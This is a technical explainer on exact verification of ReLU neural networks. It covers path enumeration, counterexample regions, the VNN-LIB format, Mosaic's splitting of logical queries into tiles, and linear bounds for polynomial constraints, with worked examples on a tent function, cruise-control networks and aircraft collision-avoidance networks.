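For the tent g(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), with z between −1 and 2, the first layer computes b₁ = α and b₂ = α − 1, where α = z. The star set for these values has center c = (0, −1), basis vector V = (1, 1) and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 2.

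1. At neuron 1, b₁ ranges from −1 to 2. Both signs occur, so the program cuts the set at α = 0.
2. In the "off" half, α lies between −1 and 0, so b₂ ranges from −2 to −1. Neuron 2 is off for all these inputs, no cut is necessary, and the output is 0.
3. In the "on" half, α lies between 0 and 2, so b₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The program cuts again, at α = 1.
4. Below this cut the output is α, and above it the output is 2 − α.

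| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| on | off | [0, 1] | z |
| on | on | [1, 2] | 2 − z |
| off | on | none | none |

Neighbouring pieces share an endpoint, which does no harm because the network is continuous and both formulas agree there.

The SMT-style search had to learn a clause to avoid "neuron 1 off, neuron 2 on". Path enumeration never creates this combination, because the range in step 2 already rules it out. But its basic version visits all three pieces even when the query would allow a shortcut.

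### Counterexample regions

Once a piece reaches the output, another linear program tests whether it overlaps the set of bad outputs. Suppose that the query for the tent is x > 0.9. The piece [−1, 0] has output 0 and passes. The other two both contain violations, so the tent has two counterexample regions:

- the interval [0, 1] with the function x = z
- the interval [1, 2] with the function x = 2 − z

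A counterexample region is a pair consisting of a polytope P of inputs and the affine function that the network computes on P. The polytope covers the whole linear region, including safe inputs such as z = 0.5 in the tent example. Tran and colleagues add the output condition to P, which leaves exactly the inputs that violate the linear query. For the tent, this shrinks the two pieces to 0.9 < z ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ z < 1.1.

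A single counterexample is enough to recover the linear region that contains it. Suppose a verifier returns only the point z = 0.95. Running the network on it gives b₁ = 0.95 and b₂ = −0.05, so neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. The program then pushes a star set through the network. At each neuron, it keeps only the half where the incoming sum has the same sign as it does at the point, so it never branches. It ends with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and x = α. If a point lies exactly on a boundary, some neuron's incoming sum is zero, and either phase gives a valid region.

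Teuber and colleagues use this step to generalize from one point to a region. Their procedure works for every piecewise linear network, not only those with ReLUs, because fixing the active piece of each neuron makes the network an affine function.

### Two ways to list all the regions

The direct way to list all counterexample regions is to let the path enumerator run until no unprocessed pieces are left, recording each region it finds. It can stop at the first violation if the goal is only to decide a query.

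The order in which the program processes the pieces matters more in the first case. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) compared two orders on 180 aircraft problems, with a ten-minute limit for each. Following one path to the output before starting the next solved about 120 problems, while advancing all the pieces together solved about 90. Most of the difference came from unsafe networks, where completing one path can reveal a violation early. The advantage disappears when the program has to visit every path, but following one path at a time still takes less memory.

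Teuber and colleagues used nnenum in their evaluation, a path enumerator that Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University maintains. The six aircraft networks found to be unsafe had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. For the network with the most regions, the first counterexample appeared after about two and a half minutes, but the full run took almost five and a half hours.

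The other way works with any complete verifier for linear queries, even one that returns only one counterexample. The program calls the verifier, finds the linear region that contains the counterexample, excludes that region from the input set and calls the verifier again. For the tent and the query x > 0.9, this could go as follows.

1. The first call returns z = 0.95. The program records the region [0, 1] and excludes it, which leaves z < 0 or z > 1.
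2. The second call returns z = 1.02. The program records [1, 2] and excludes it too, which leaves z < 0.
3. The third call returns "safe", so the list is complete.

The procedure terminates because there are finitely many activation patterns and every "unsafe" answer rules out at least one. If the procedure excluded only the counterexample itself, it might never terminate, because there are infinitely many points between 0.9 and 1.1 and the verifier could return a new one each time.

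This argument requires a complete verifier, since an "unsafe" answer without a real counterexample gives the program nothing to expand. It also requires the exclusion to cover the region's boundary. If the second call still allowed z = 1, the verifier might return that point, the program might expand it to [0, 1] again, and the loop might never end.

Excluding a region also complicates the input set. A point lies outside a polytope if it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities, so the remaining set is defined by an "or" of several conditions and is usually not a polytope. The number of calls is at least the number of regions, which would mean tens of thousands of calls for some of the aircraft networks. The advantage is that Mosaic can use a faster linear verifier as soon as one appears. Each new query also covers a subset of the previous query's inputs, so a verifier that learns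 clauses could in principle reuse them in later queries.

### Moving from one region to the next

Instead of pushing the whole input set through the network, a program can start in one linear region and move to its neighbours. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that does this. (Verification methods for barrier functions, which a later section covers, also enumerate regions.)

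In a network with one hidden layer, each region is defined by one linear inequality per neuron. To find a region's neighbours, the program reverses one inequality at a time and uses linear programming to test whether the new set of inequalities has a solution. If it does, there is a region on the other side of that boundary. The program adds that region to a queue unless it has already seen the same activation pattern, and stops when the queue is empty.

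On the tent, the traversal starts from [0, 1]. Reversing z ≥ 0 leads to [−1, 0], and reversing z ≤ 1 leads to [1, 2]. From [−1, 0], reversing neuron 2's inequality would require both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 1, so there is no neighbour in that direction. The traversal finds the same three regions as path enumeration.

In deeper networks, a second-layer neuron receives a different affine function of the input on each side of a first-layer boundary. Crossing that boundary therefore changes the second-layer inequalities as well as the sign of one first-layer inequality. For this reason, Xu and colleagues traverse the network level by level, moving first between the regions of the first layer, then between the smaller regions that the second layer creates inside each of them, and so on.

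They argue that methods that push the whole set forward can begin their analysis only after the full forward pass, whereas traversal can stop at any time. This objection is fair when the program advances all pieces layer by layer, but it is much weaker against an enumerator that follows one path at a time, which also produces its first finished region early. Traversal is more useful for questions about the area around a particular input, because it explores outward from there. However, it has to store the patterns it has visited, while in path enumeration the cuts automatically make the patterns distinct.

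### How many regions are there?

In the worst case, path enumeration solves one linear feasibility problem for each of the 2^N on/off patterns. But many of these patterns can't occur for any input, especially when the network has far more neurons than input dimensions.

Geometry gives a much lower bound for a single hidden layer. With one input, N neurons place at most N breakpoints on a line and create at most N + 1 pieces, so the tent's two neurons can't produce more than three. With two inputs, each neuron draws a straight line across the plane, and N lines divide the plane into at most

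1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. For 20 neurons that is 211, while 2^20 is 1,048,576. Xu and colleagues trained such a network and found 91 regions in the square they examined, since some of the lines cross outside the square. For a fixed number of inputs I, the maximum grows roughly like N^I/I!, which is a polynomial in N.

Additional layers can multiply the number of regions. Xu and colleagues' second example has two inputs, ten neurons in the first layer and five in the second. The formula gives a maximum of 56 regions after the first layer and 16 smaller ones inside each, or 896 in total. The trained network had 20 regions after the first layer. It had only 41 after the second because many of the second layer's lines don't cross a given first-layer region.

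Deep networks can still have exponentially many regions. If the tent's height is doubled so that it maps the interval from 0 to 2 onto itself, each repeated application folds the interval in half and doubles the number of pieces. Ten applications use 20 neurons and create 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer could create at most 21. The weights must be set precisely to produce so many folds. Bak and colleagues report that the number of paths is significantly below 2^N in many practical problems, but this is an empirical observation, and no theorem guarantees it for other networks.

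The difficulty of enumeration also depends on the input set. A neuron is unstable if its incoming sum can take both signs over that set. Stable neurons never cut the set, so the work of exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, as Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) note in *NNV3*. This helps explain why verifiers can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs when the input set is a small neighbourhood of one image. The aircraft queries that Teuber and colleagues checked, by contrast, cover the full input range, and the networks have only 270 ReLUs.

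### Avoiding cuts with coarser shapes

Like Planet and NeuralSAT, an enumerator can use approximations to discard whole branches. It encloses all the outputs of a branch in a simpler shape and discards the branch if this shape doesn't touch the set of bad outputs. Otherwise, it has to use a tighter shape or cut the branch's set as before.

Tran and colleagues' approximate method keeps a single star set without splitting it. For each unstable neuron, it adds one variable and the three inequalities of the triangle that Planet also uses. On the aircraft networks, the method was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex, even without parallel processing, but it can't settle every query.

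Zonotopes are coarser still. A zonotope is a star set whose P is a plain box, with every entry of α between −1 and 1. Finding the largest value of a weighted sum over a box takes one addition per entry instead of a linear program. The price is that zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent a triangle. The zonotope method therefore encloses the bent graph of an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram. If the incoming sum b lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output becomes

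f = λb + β, with λ = u/(u − l) and β anywhere from 0 to −λl.

Suppose that the tent's output must stay between 0 and 1. With no cuts, the parallelograms give the same inconclusive output range as Planet's triangles, from −2/3 to 4/3. The program then cuts at neuron 1. In the "off" half the output is 0. In the "on" half, b₂ lies between −1 and 1, so f₂ = (z − 1)/2 + β with β between 0 and 1/2. The output is

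z − 2f₂ = z − (z − 1) − 2β = 1 − 2β,

which lies between 0 and 1. The rule holds, and the program has proved it with two branches instead of three.

nnenum uses several levels of abstraction in this way. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists zonotopes and a method that tracks one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron. Neither affects completeness, because nnenum can always fall back on exact star sets. Bak and colleagues' improved enumerator, even before these later additions, was the first method to solve all 180 of their aircraft problems in under ten minutes each on a laptop. It was also over 100 times faster than the original implementation.

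Newer tools have overtaken nnenum on general benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it 11th of 13 tools. That ranking adds up scores from all benchmarks, and nnenum entered only 12 of the 24 in the regular track and ran without a graphics processor. Mosaic also needs a tool to list every region, but the competition gives full marks for a single counterexample, so it does not measure how fast a tool can do this.

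Coarser shapes help least with that task when the network is badly unsafe. They can discard only branches that contain no violations of the linear query, so the program still has to keep splitting branches until it reaches each counterexample region.

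## How is a formula of any logical shape cut into queries a network verifier accepts?

A path enumerator starts from one polytope of inputs and compares each finished piece with a set of bad outputs. Rules from physics rarely have this form, because they place different conditions on the outputs in different parts of the input space. A program therefore has to rewrite such a rule as a list of simpler queries first, and how it does this determines how often the verifier repeats work.

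### Normalized queries

Teuber and colleagues call a query normalized if it has the form

(input conditions) and (case 1 or case 2 or …).

The input conditions involve only inputs, and all of them must hold. Each case is a list of atoms that must all hold, and each atom involves outputs and possibly inputs.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits this form. A cruise-control network reads the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the other car (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). Its output y, the suggested acceleration, must stay between −3 and 1. The query describes the bad behaviour, so it combines the six input bounds with two cases, y < −3 or y > 1.

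The tent query does not fit:

(z ≤ 1 and x > z² + 0.3) or (z > 1 and (x < 0 or x > 1)).

The conditions z ≤ 1 and z > 1 belong to different branches, so no single list of input conditions can cover the whole query. The query also contains a square, which most network verifiers reject however the formula is arranged.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers usually read queries in the VNN-LIB format. A problem consists of a network in ONNX, a widely used file format for trained models, and a text file of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The constraints use the syntax of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. The version that Demarchi and colleagues describe covers only feed-forward networks, which have no loops.

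*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) lists several limits of this original format. A query can refer to only one network and cannot mention its hidden neurons. A query can only check whether a bad input exists, so users have to negate their rules by hand. The format has no notation for whole arrays, so a robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in the file, with separate bounds for every pixel.

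*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the format also had no official grammar and that solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. It isn't clear whether the original format allowed polynomials. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a subset of linear real arithmetic. Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, which include multiplication, but they also list nonlinear arithmetic among the new version's features.

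Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, has a formal grammar that clearly permits polynomials. With X[0] for the input and Y[0] for the output, the tent query becomes

```
(assert (or (and (<= X[0] 1.0)
                 (> Y[0] (+ (* X[0] X[0]) 0.3)))
            (and (> X[0] 1.0)
                 (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 1.0)))))
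```

The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not". This doesn't limit what it can express, because users can move each negation inward until it reaches an atom and then reverse the comparison, so "not z ≤ 1" becomes z > 1. The grammar also lacks division, so a user would write the braking rule p ≥ v²/(2B) as 2B·p ≥ v², with a number in place of 2B.

A query can now also involve several networks, networks with several input or output arrays, and the values of hidden neurons. A user can declare the same network twice and compare its outputs for two inputs, for example to check whether raising an input can lower the output. Declaring the two copies equal lets the solver reuse bounds derived for one copy on the other. Every variable has a number type, which can be a particular floating-point format or the real numbers.

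A verifier does not have to support all of this. The standard names subsets of the language, and a tool can use a common command-line interface to report which features it supports. Roy and colleagues included this so that developers could adopt the format without adding support for nonlinear arithmetic or multiple networks. The tent query is therefore valid VNN-LIB 2.0, but a compliant verifier may still reject it, and another program then has to break it into parts that the verifier accepts.

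### Expanding the formula into separate cases

The most direct approach is to rewrite the query in disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "ands", and send each "and" to the verifier separately. For the tent, this gives three queries:

- z ≤ 1 and x > z² + 0.3
- z > 1 and x < 0
- z > 1 and x > 1

*DNNV* (2021), by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, describes a framework that automates this for linear rules. DNNV negates the rule, expands it into cases, and represents each case as a polytope. For each polytope, it adds layers to the end of the network so that a violation occurs exactly when the extended network's first output is no larger than its second. Every case then has the same simple form, so the method works with many verifiers. The original rule holds exactly when all the resulting problems hold.

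Expansion has two costs. One is the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A query of the form

(a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and … and (a₂₀ or b₂₀)

has only 40 atoms, but expanding it produces 2^20 cases, or over a million.

The other problem is repeated work on the network. Two of the tent's three queries concern the inputs z > 1. A path enumerator would push this set through the network once to check for x < 0 and again to check for x > 1, although it gets the same piece, x = 2 − z, both times. This hardly matters on the tent, but on a large network the enumerator may have to cut the input set into thousands of pieces, and this cutting takes most of the time. Once a piece is finished, testing it against another output case takes only one more linear program. It is therefore much faster to give the enumerator all the output cases for an input set at once.

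Teuber and colleagues illustrate the waste with a diagram of three input areas. With one query per output case, a reachability tool would explore two of the areas three times each and the third twice. With one query per area, it would explore each area once. (The accompanying text counts seven unsafe regions in total, although these visits add up to eight.)

Another way to merge output cases is to build the "or" into the network, as Bunel and colleagues did with maxima. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a sum instead. For the tent's cases with z > 1, the question becomes whether

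ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) > 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is positive exactly when x < 0 or x > 1. But the sum does not combine branches with different input conditions, which is why the tent query isn't normalized.

### Mosaic's outer and inner loops

Mosaic groups the cases by input before it calls the verifier. It sorts the atoms by whether they are linear and whether they involve only inputs, then runs two nested loops.

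1. **Find an assignment.** A SAT solver looks for truth values that make the Boolean skeleton true, and an arithmetic solver checks that the corresponding atoms can hold together.
2. **Fix the tile.** Mosaic keeps the truth values of the linear atoms that involve only inputs. These define a polytope of inputs, which is the tile. Teuber and colleagues call it an *azulejo*, after the Portuguese and Spanish word for a glazed tile.
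3. **Collect the output cases.** With those truth values fixed, an inner loop enumerates the other satisfying assignments. It records the linear output conditions of each one as a case. The tile and its cases together form a normalized linear query.
4. **Store the nonlinear conditions.** A similar loop enumerates the possible combinations of nonlinear atoms for the tile. The linear verifier never sees these. Mosaic keeps them for a later exact check.
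5. **Block the tile.** Mosaic adds a clause that rules out this combination of truth values for the linear input atoms, then goes back to step 1. It stops when the SAT solver finds no further assignment.

The tent query has one linear input atom, z ≤ 1 (A), two linear output atoms, x < 0 (C) and x > 1 (D), and one nonlinear atom, x > z² + 0.3 (B). If the SAT solver first makes A and B true and C and D false, the arithmetic solver accepts this, since z = 0 and x = 0.5 satisfy all four conditions. The tile is z ≤ 1. The inner loop then finds that D can also be true but C cannot, because B implies x ≥ 0.3. The two output cases are therefore 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x > 1, and Mosaic stores B for the exact check.

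After Mosaic blocks A, the next assignment must make A false. The new tile is z > 1, with the output cases x < 0 and x > 1. Blocking this tile leaves no assignments, so the search ends with two queries:

| Tile | Output cases for the linear verifier | Nonlinear condition for the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, or x > 1 | x > z² + 0.3 |
| z > 1 | x < 0, or x > 1 | none needed |

The query for z ≤ 1 approximates the original condition poorly. Its two cases together amount to x ≥ 0, which is true everywhere on the tent, so the verifier would report both linear regions in this tile as violations. Before the decomposition, Mosaic adds linear atoms that bound the parabola, which prevents many such false alarms. The loops process these like any other atoms, so those that involve only inputs also cut the tiles. With a simple approximation of this kind, the cruise-control query becomes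 20 normalized queries with up to 10 output cases each.

Ordinary DPLL(T) is a special case of this procedure. If we label every atom as a linear input atom, step 2 fixes all the truth values at once and the inner loops have nothing left to vary. Each "tile" is then one complete combination of atoms that the arithmetic solver has accepted. Of the 10 combinations that make the tent's skeleton true, five are arithmetically possible, so this would produce five queries. Two of them concern z ≤ 1 and three concern z > 1, so a path enumerator would visit both areas repeatedly. (Mosaic cannot stop at the first combination that passes, as DPLL(T) usually does, because it has not yet consulted the network.)

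### Discarding impossible combinations

The arithmetic checks in these loops treat the network's inputs and outputs as ordinary unknowns, ignoring how the network relates them, and test whether any values could satisfy the atoms. The problems stay small because the number of unknowns does not depend on the number of neurons. N³V, which implements Mosaic for ReLU networks, builds on the SAT solver PicoSAT and the SMT solver Z3. It runs the checks during the enumeration, so impossible combinations never reach the network verifier.

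A failed check can rule out many combinations at once. Suppose the SAT solver proposes A, B and C true and D false. B and C alone already conflict, because x cannot be both above z² + 0.3 and below 0. A set of conditions that cannot all be true together is called an unsatisfiable core. From this core, the solver learns "not B or not C", which removes four of the 10 combinations that make the skeleton true, whereas blocking only the proposed assignment would have removed one.

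Other conflicts, like the one between C and D, involve only linear atoms, and N³V also gives these to the SAT solver. In the tent example, the clauses for these two conflicts eliminate exactly the five impossible combinations. N³V also caches combinations that have passed a check to reuse the answer.

Partial models reduce the number of cases further. Once A and B are true, the tent's skeleton is true whatever the values of C and D. The solver can leave both atoms undecided and record one case instead of separate cases for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x > 1. If it can leave 10 atoms undecided, one partial model can replace up to 1,024 complete ones.

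For the aircraft networks, Teuber and colleagues also introduced a predicate that is true when a particular output is the maximum. Each network has nine outputs, one for each possible advisory, and the advisory with the best score is chosen. The original queries compared the outputs in pairs, with atoms such as x₁ ≤ x₂. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orderings, but the choice depends only on which output is largest, which leaves nine cases. With the new predicate, Mosaic doesn't have to enumerate the orderings of the other outputs.

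### Are the pieces equivalent to the original query?

Splitting the query must neither lose violations nor introduce new ones. Teuber and colleagues prove that a point satisfies the original query exactly when, for at least one tile, it satisfies both the linear query and the stored nonlinear formula.

This process loses no solutions. Suppose an input z and output x satisfy the original query. The truth values of the atoms at this point make the skeleton true. The arithmetic checks cannot reject these values, because they all occur together at the point, so the enumeration covers this combination. The point therefore lies in the tile given by the linear input atoms, satisfies the case given there by the linear output atoms, and satisfies the stored formula given by the nonlinear atoms.

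Conversely, a point that satisfies one of the pieces also satisfies a combination of atoms that the SAT solver found. Every such combination makes the skeleton true, so the point satisfies the original query.

This second step depends on how Mosaic stores the nonlinear atoms. Consider the query

(x < 0 and x² > z) or (x > 1 and x² ≤ z).

In Mosaic's definition, each entry of the stored formula contains the linear atoms as well as the nonlinear ones, so the exact check tests x > 1 together with x² ≤ z. It therefore rejects the point z = 1.5, x = 2, which satisfies neither half of the original query. If a program stored the linear and nonlinear parts as two unrelated lists, the linear query would be "x < 0 or x > 1" and the nonlinear formula would be "x² > z or x² ≤ z", which is always true, so the point would pass both tests.

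The linear queries are equivalent to the original only when combined with the exact check. On their own they admit more points, as in the tent's first tile, so without the check the result is conclusive only if every query returns "safe".

### Do the tiles overlap?

Teuber and colleagues also state that no two tiles share a point, a property they call flatness. This is meant to guarantee that a reachability tool never explores the same inputs twice.

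No input lies in two different tiles. Each tile assigns a truth value to every linear input atom, so two different tiles assign different values to at least one of them, say z ≤ 1. Inputs in one tile then satisfy z ≤ 1, and inputs in the other satisfy z > 1.

The argument fails if a tile leaves an atom undecided, as a partial model does. In the tent example, the skeleton is true whenever B and D are true, because B satisfies the first half when A is true and D satisfies the second when A is false. A solver could therefore return the partial model "B and D" with no value for z ≤ 1. The tile would then be the whole interval from −1 to 2, which overlaps every other tile.

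Teuber and colleagues' definitions allow this. They require only that the sets of atoms together describe the query, and one of their examples leaves out an atom. But the proof assumes that every set contains each atom or its negation.

There are two straightforward ways to close the gap. Mosaic could require a truth value for every linear input atom and let the solver omit only the other atoms, which makes the proof valid but may produce more tiles. Or it could rely on the blocking clauses. For example, after a tile defined by z ≤ 1 and z > −0.5, the blocking clause is "z > 1 or z ≤ −0.5". If every later tile must explicitly satisfy one of these conditions, none can overlap the earlier tile, even if they leave other atoms undecided.

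Nonlinear input atoms cause a similar problem in the formula that defines the set of queries. Take the query

(z² > 2 and x > 1) or (z² ≤ 2 and x < 0).

The example has no linear input atoms, so one tile should cover all inputs. But the procedure as given by the formula first separates the two signs of z² > 2 and then drops this atom from the linear queries because it is nonlinear, which leaves two queries over the same inputs. The procedure that Teuber and colleagues describe in words avoids this by fixing only the linear input atoms before enumerating the rest. It yields a single query with the cases x > 1 and x < 0.

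None of this affects whether Mosaic's answers are correct. Overlapping tiles make the verifier examine some inputs more than once, but they do not make it miss violations or report false ones. Soundness and completeness depend on the equivalence result, which does not require disjoint tiles.

Flatness also doesn't guarantee the fewest possible tiles. If two neighbouring tiles have the same output cases, a single query could cover both. A linear region that crosses a tile boundary appears in the results for both tiles, because each query starts again at the network's first layer. If a query had the additional input atom z ≤ 0.5, for example, the tent's region [0, 1] would be split between two tiles, and the enumerator would process each half separately.

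### How many queries remain?

Teuber and colleagues counted the queries at several stages for their cruise-control and aircraft studies. The aircraft study uses one network for each advisory the pilot may have received previously. In the table, "possible conjunctions" are the combinations of linear atoms the Boolean skeleton allows, and "feasible conjunctions" are those left after the arithmetic checks. The last column gives the number of checks N³V ran to produce the queries.

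| Network | Possible conjunctions | Feasible conjunctions | Mosaic queries | Arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 | 261 |
| Cruise control, fallback version | 5,100 | 72 | 15 | 235 |
| Aircraft: do not climb | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 | 11,400 |
| Aircraft: do not descend | 88.9 million | 10,400 | 1,800 | 12,000 |
| Aircraft: descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 451.3 billion | 58,800 | 12,500 | 66,400 |
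| Aircraft: climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 374.4 billion | 62,500 | 13,100 | 70,400 |
| Aircraft: strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 9.1 trillion | 64,100 | 18,600 | 75,800 |
| Aircraft: strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 18.2 trillion | 76,000 | 21,800 | 88,500 |
| Aircraft: strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 | 78,500 |
| Aircraft: strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 19.4 trillion | 67,700 | 18,600 | 79,800 |

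The largest count, 39.0 trillion, is for the network that follows an advisory to strengthen the descent to 2,500 feet per minute. Without the skeleton's restrictions, the 110 atoms involved would allow roughly 10^33 combinations.

The 39.0 trillion is an upper bound on the number of cases a rewriting program would produce. Teuber and colleagues calculated it from the Boolean skeleton with a model counter, a program that counts satisfying assignments without listing them. They did not run DNNV on this query, and could not have done so directly, because DNNV does not accept nonlinear rules. A rewriting program may produce far fewer cases, since it does not need to give every atom a truth value. For example, the tent's skeleton allows seven combinations of the three linear atoms, but expanding the formula gives only three cases.

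Grouping by input accounts for only a small part of the reduction in the table. For the same network, the arithmetic checks cut 39.0 trillion conjunctions to 66,700, a factor of almost 600 million. Grouping then cuts 66,700 to 19,000, a factor of 3.5, and across all ten rows its factor is between about 3.4 and 5.8. This smaller factor is the fairest measure of what Mosaic's grouping adds, because a DPLL(T) search with early arithmetic checks would also avoid listing trillions of combinations.

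Even this factor is not a measured speedup. A query with four output cases takes longer than a query with one, though usually less time than four separate runs of a path enumerator. Grouping the cases would save nothing with a verifier that lacks built-in support for "or", such as PICID, because it would have to split them apart again.

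## How are polynomial constraints replaced by linear ones without missing a violation?

To reduce false alarms, Mosaic adds linear atoms to the query before cutting it into tiles. For the tent, these atoms bound the parabola in x > z² + 0.3 from both sides. Teuber and colleagues call this step linearization.

### Outer and inner bounds

Suppose every variable stays within a known range. An outer bound of a nonlinear atom is a linear condition that holds everywhere in that range that the atom holds. An inner bound is a linear condition that holds only where the atom holds. Either bound can combine several linear atoms with "and" or "or".

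For the tent, z lies between −1 and 2. The parabola z² is convex, so its tangents lie below it and a chord between two of its points lies above it:

- The tangent at z = 0 gives z² ≥ 0.
- The tangent at z = 1 gives z² ≥ 2z − 1.
- The chord from z = −1 to z = 2 gives z² ≤ z + 2.

Any point that satisfies the atom x > z² + 0.3 also satisfies x > 0.3 and x > 2z − 0.7, which form the outer bound. Any point with x > z + 2.3 satisfies the atom, so this is an inner bound. At z = 0.5, the atom requires x > 0.55, the outer bound requires x > 0.3 and the inner bound requires x > 2.8. If x is between 0.3 and 2.8 there, the linear bounds don't determine whether the atom holds.

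Even these rough bounds remove one of the two false alarms in the tile z ≤ 1. On the region [−1, 0] the output is 0, which fails x > 0.3. On [0, 1] the output is z, and both outer conditions hold for 0.3 < z < 0.7, so the verifier still reports that region. Mosaic must reject it later with an exact check.

A better-placed tangent would have removed this alarm too. The tangent at z = 0.5 gives z² ≥ z − 0.25, which turns the atom into x > z + 0.05, and no point with x = z satisfies that. SMT solvers often choose their lines this way. In *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018), when a candidate solution turns out to be spurious, the solver adds a tangent or chords around that point and searches again. Mosaic instead fixes its bounds before it runs the network. Adding lines on demand would change the linear query each time, and the path enumerator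 might have to repeat hours of work.

### Why Mosaic keeps the original atom

The simplest approach, replacing an atom with its outer bound, is safe when the atom appears without a "not", as in the tent query, but it can hide violations when the atom is negated. Suppose the bad behaviour were "not (x > z² + 0.3)". The tent behaves this way at z = 0.5, where its output of 0.5 is below 0.55. But this point satisfies both outer conditions, so the negated formula is false there after the replacement, and the verifier would miss the violation.

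The same problem arises in optimization. *Approximating nonlinear functions*, a tutorial for the modelling language JuMP, builds an outer approximation of the logarithm and notes that it does not work if the user wants to minimize the result.

Mosaic avoids the problem by adding two implications for each nonlinear atom and leaving the atom in the formula:

(atom implies outer bound) and (inner bound implies atom).

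If the SAT solver makes the atom true, the first implication forces the outer bound to be true. If it makes the atom false, the second implication forces the inner bound to be false. The correct bound therefore applies however many negations surround the atom. In the example above, a false atom requires only x ≤ z + 2.3, and the violation at z = 0.5 satisfies this.

The new formula is equivalent to the old one because both implications are true at every point in the range, so adding them with "and" doesn't change which points satisfy the formula. Mosaic approximates only when it passes a query to the linear verifier and leaves out the nonlinear atoms. Each case in that query is a list of conditions that must all hold. Dropping some of them can add points but never remove any, so the verifier may report false violations but cannot miss a real one.

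The linear bounds are valid only on the ranges they were built for. For example, the chord z² ≤ z + 2 fails at z = 3, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 5. Suppose an engineer extended the tent's inputs to 3 but kept the old chord. A network with output 6 at z = 3 would violate the original query, since z > 1 and x > 1. But the second implication would be false there, because the inner bound 6 > 5.3 holds and the atom 6 > 9.3 does not. The enlarged formula would therefore exclude this point, and Mosaic could incorrectly answer "safe". To prevent this, Teuber and colleagues require ranges for all inputs and outputs, and the query must restrict the variables to those ranges.

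Bounds that involve only inputs also cut the tiles. For the cruise-control atom p ≥ v²/(2B), with v between 0 and 100, Teuber and colleagues give the inner bound

(v > 50 and p ≥ 100²/(2B)) or (v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 50²/(2B)).

With the paper's value of B = 100, this requires a gap of 50 at the higher speeds and 12.5 at the lower ones. The bound is a step function that stays on the safe side of the parabola.

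### Breaking an expression into one-variable pieces

Drawing tangents and chords by hand works for one square, but rules from physics can contain many variables. Mosaic uses the approximation method of Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, who developed it to verify neural controllers together with the motion of the machine they steer. OVERT first rewrites an expression as a chain of simple steps, each of which is either linear or a nonlinear function of one variable. One of their examples is sin(a² + b − log c), with a, b and c all between 1 and 2. With auxiliary variables it becomes

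s = a², t = log c, u = s + b − t, result = sin u.

Each variable's range is computed from the ranges of the variables before it in the chain. Since s lies between 1 and 4 and t between 0 and about 0.69, u lies between about 1.31 and 6. OVERT therefore only has to bound the sine on that interval.

Products take more work, because a·p depends on two variables at once. OVERT uses the identity

a·p = exp(log a + log p),

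which contains only one-variable functions and a sum. The logarithm needs positive arguments, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each factor to run from a small positive number ξ to 1 + ξ. This leaves one product of positive factors plus linear terms. The price is that a single product now needs bounds on two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own error.

OVERT then bounds each one-variable function on its own. It divides the range into stretches where the function is convex and stretches where it is concave. On a convex stretch, chords form the upper bound and tangents the lower bound, and on a concave stretch the roles are reversed. The user chooses the number of line segments n per stretch, and OVERT places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, the condition for the best breakpoint xᵢ is

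f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

so the curve's slope at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining its two neighbours. For z², this gives 2xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁, which means equal spacing. A chord over an interval of width w rises above z² by at most w²/4, so on [−1, 2] the largest error is 2.25 with one segment, 0.56 with two and 0.25 with three.

OVERT finds the breakpoints with a numerical solver, which may not place them perfectly. Imperfect breakpoints loosen the upper bound on a convex stretch, but the bound is still valid because any chord of a convex function lies above the function. To guard against rounding errors, OVERT also raises each upper bound and lowers each lower bound by a small amount.

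Mosaic then eliminates the auxiliary variables, because the network verifier accepts only constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For instance, an upper bound on s − t is the upper bound on s minus the lower bound on t. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the whole polynomial, each made of linear functions combined using max and min.

### A linear bound for a maximum

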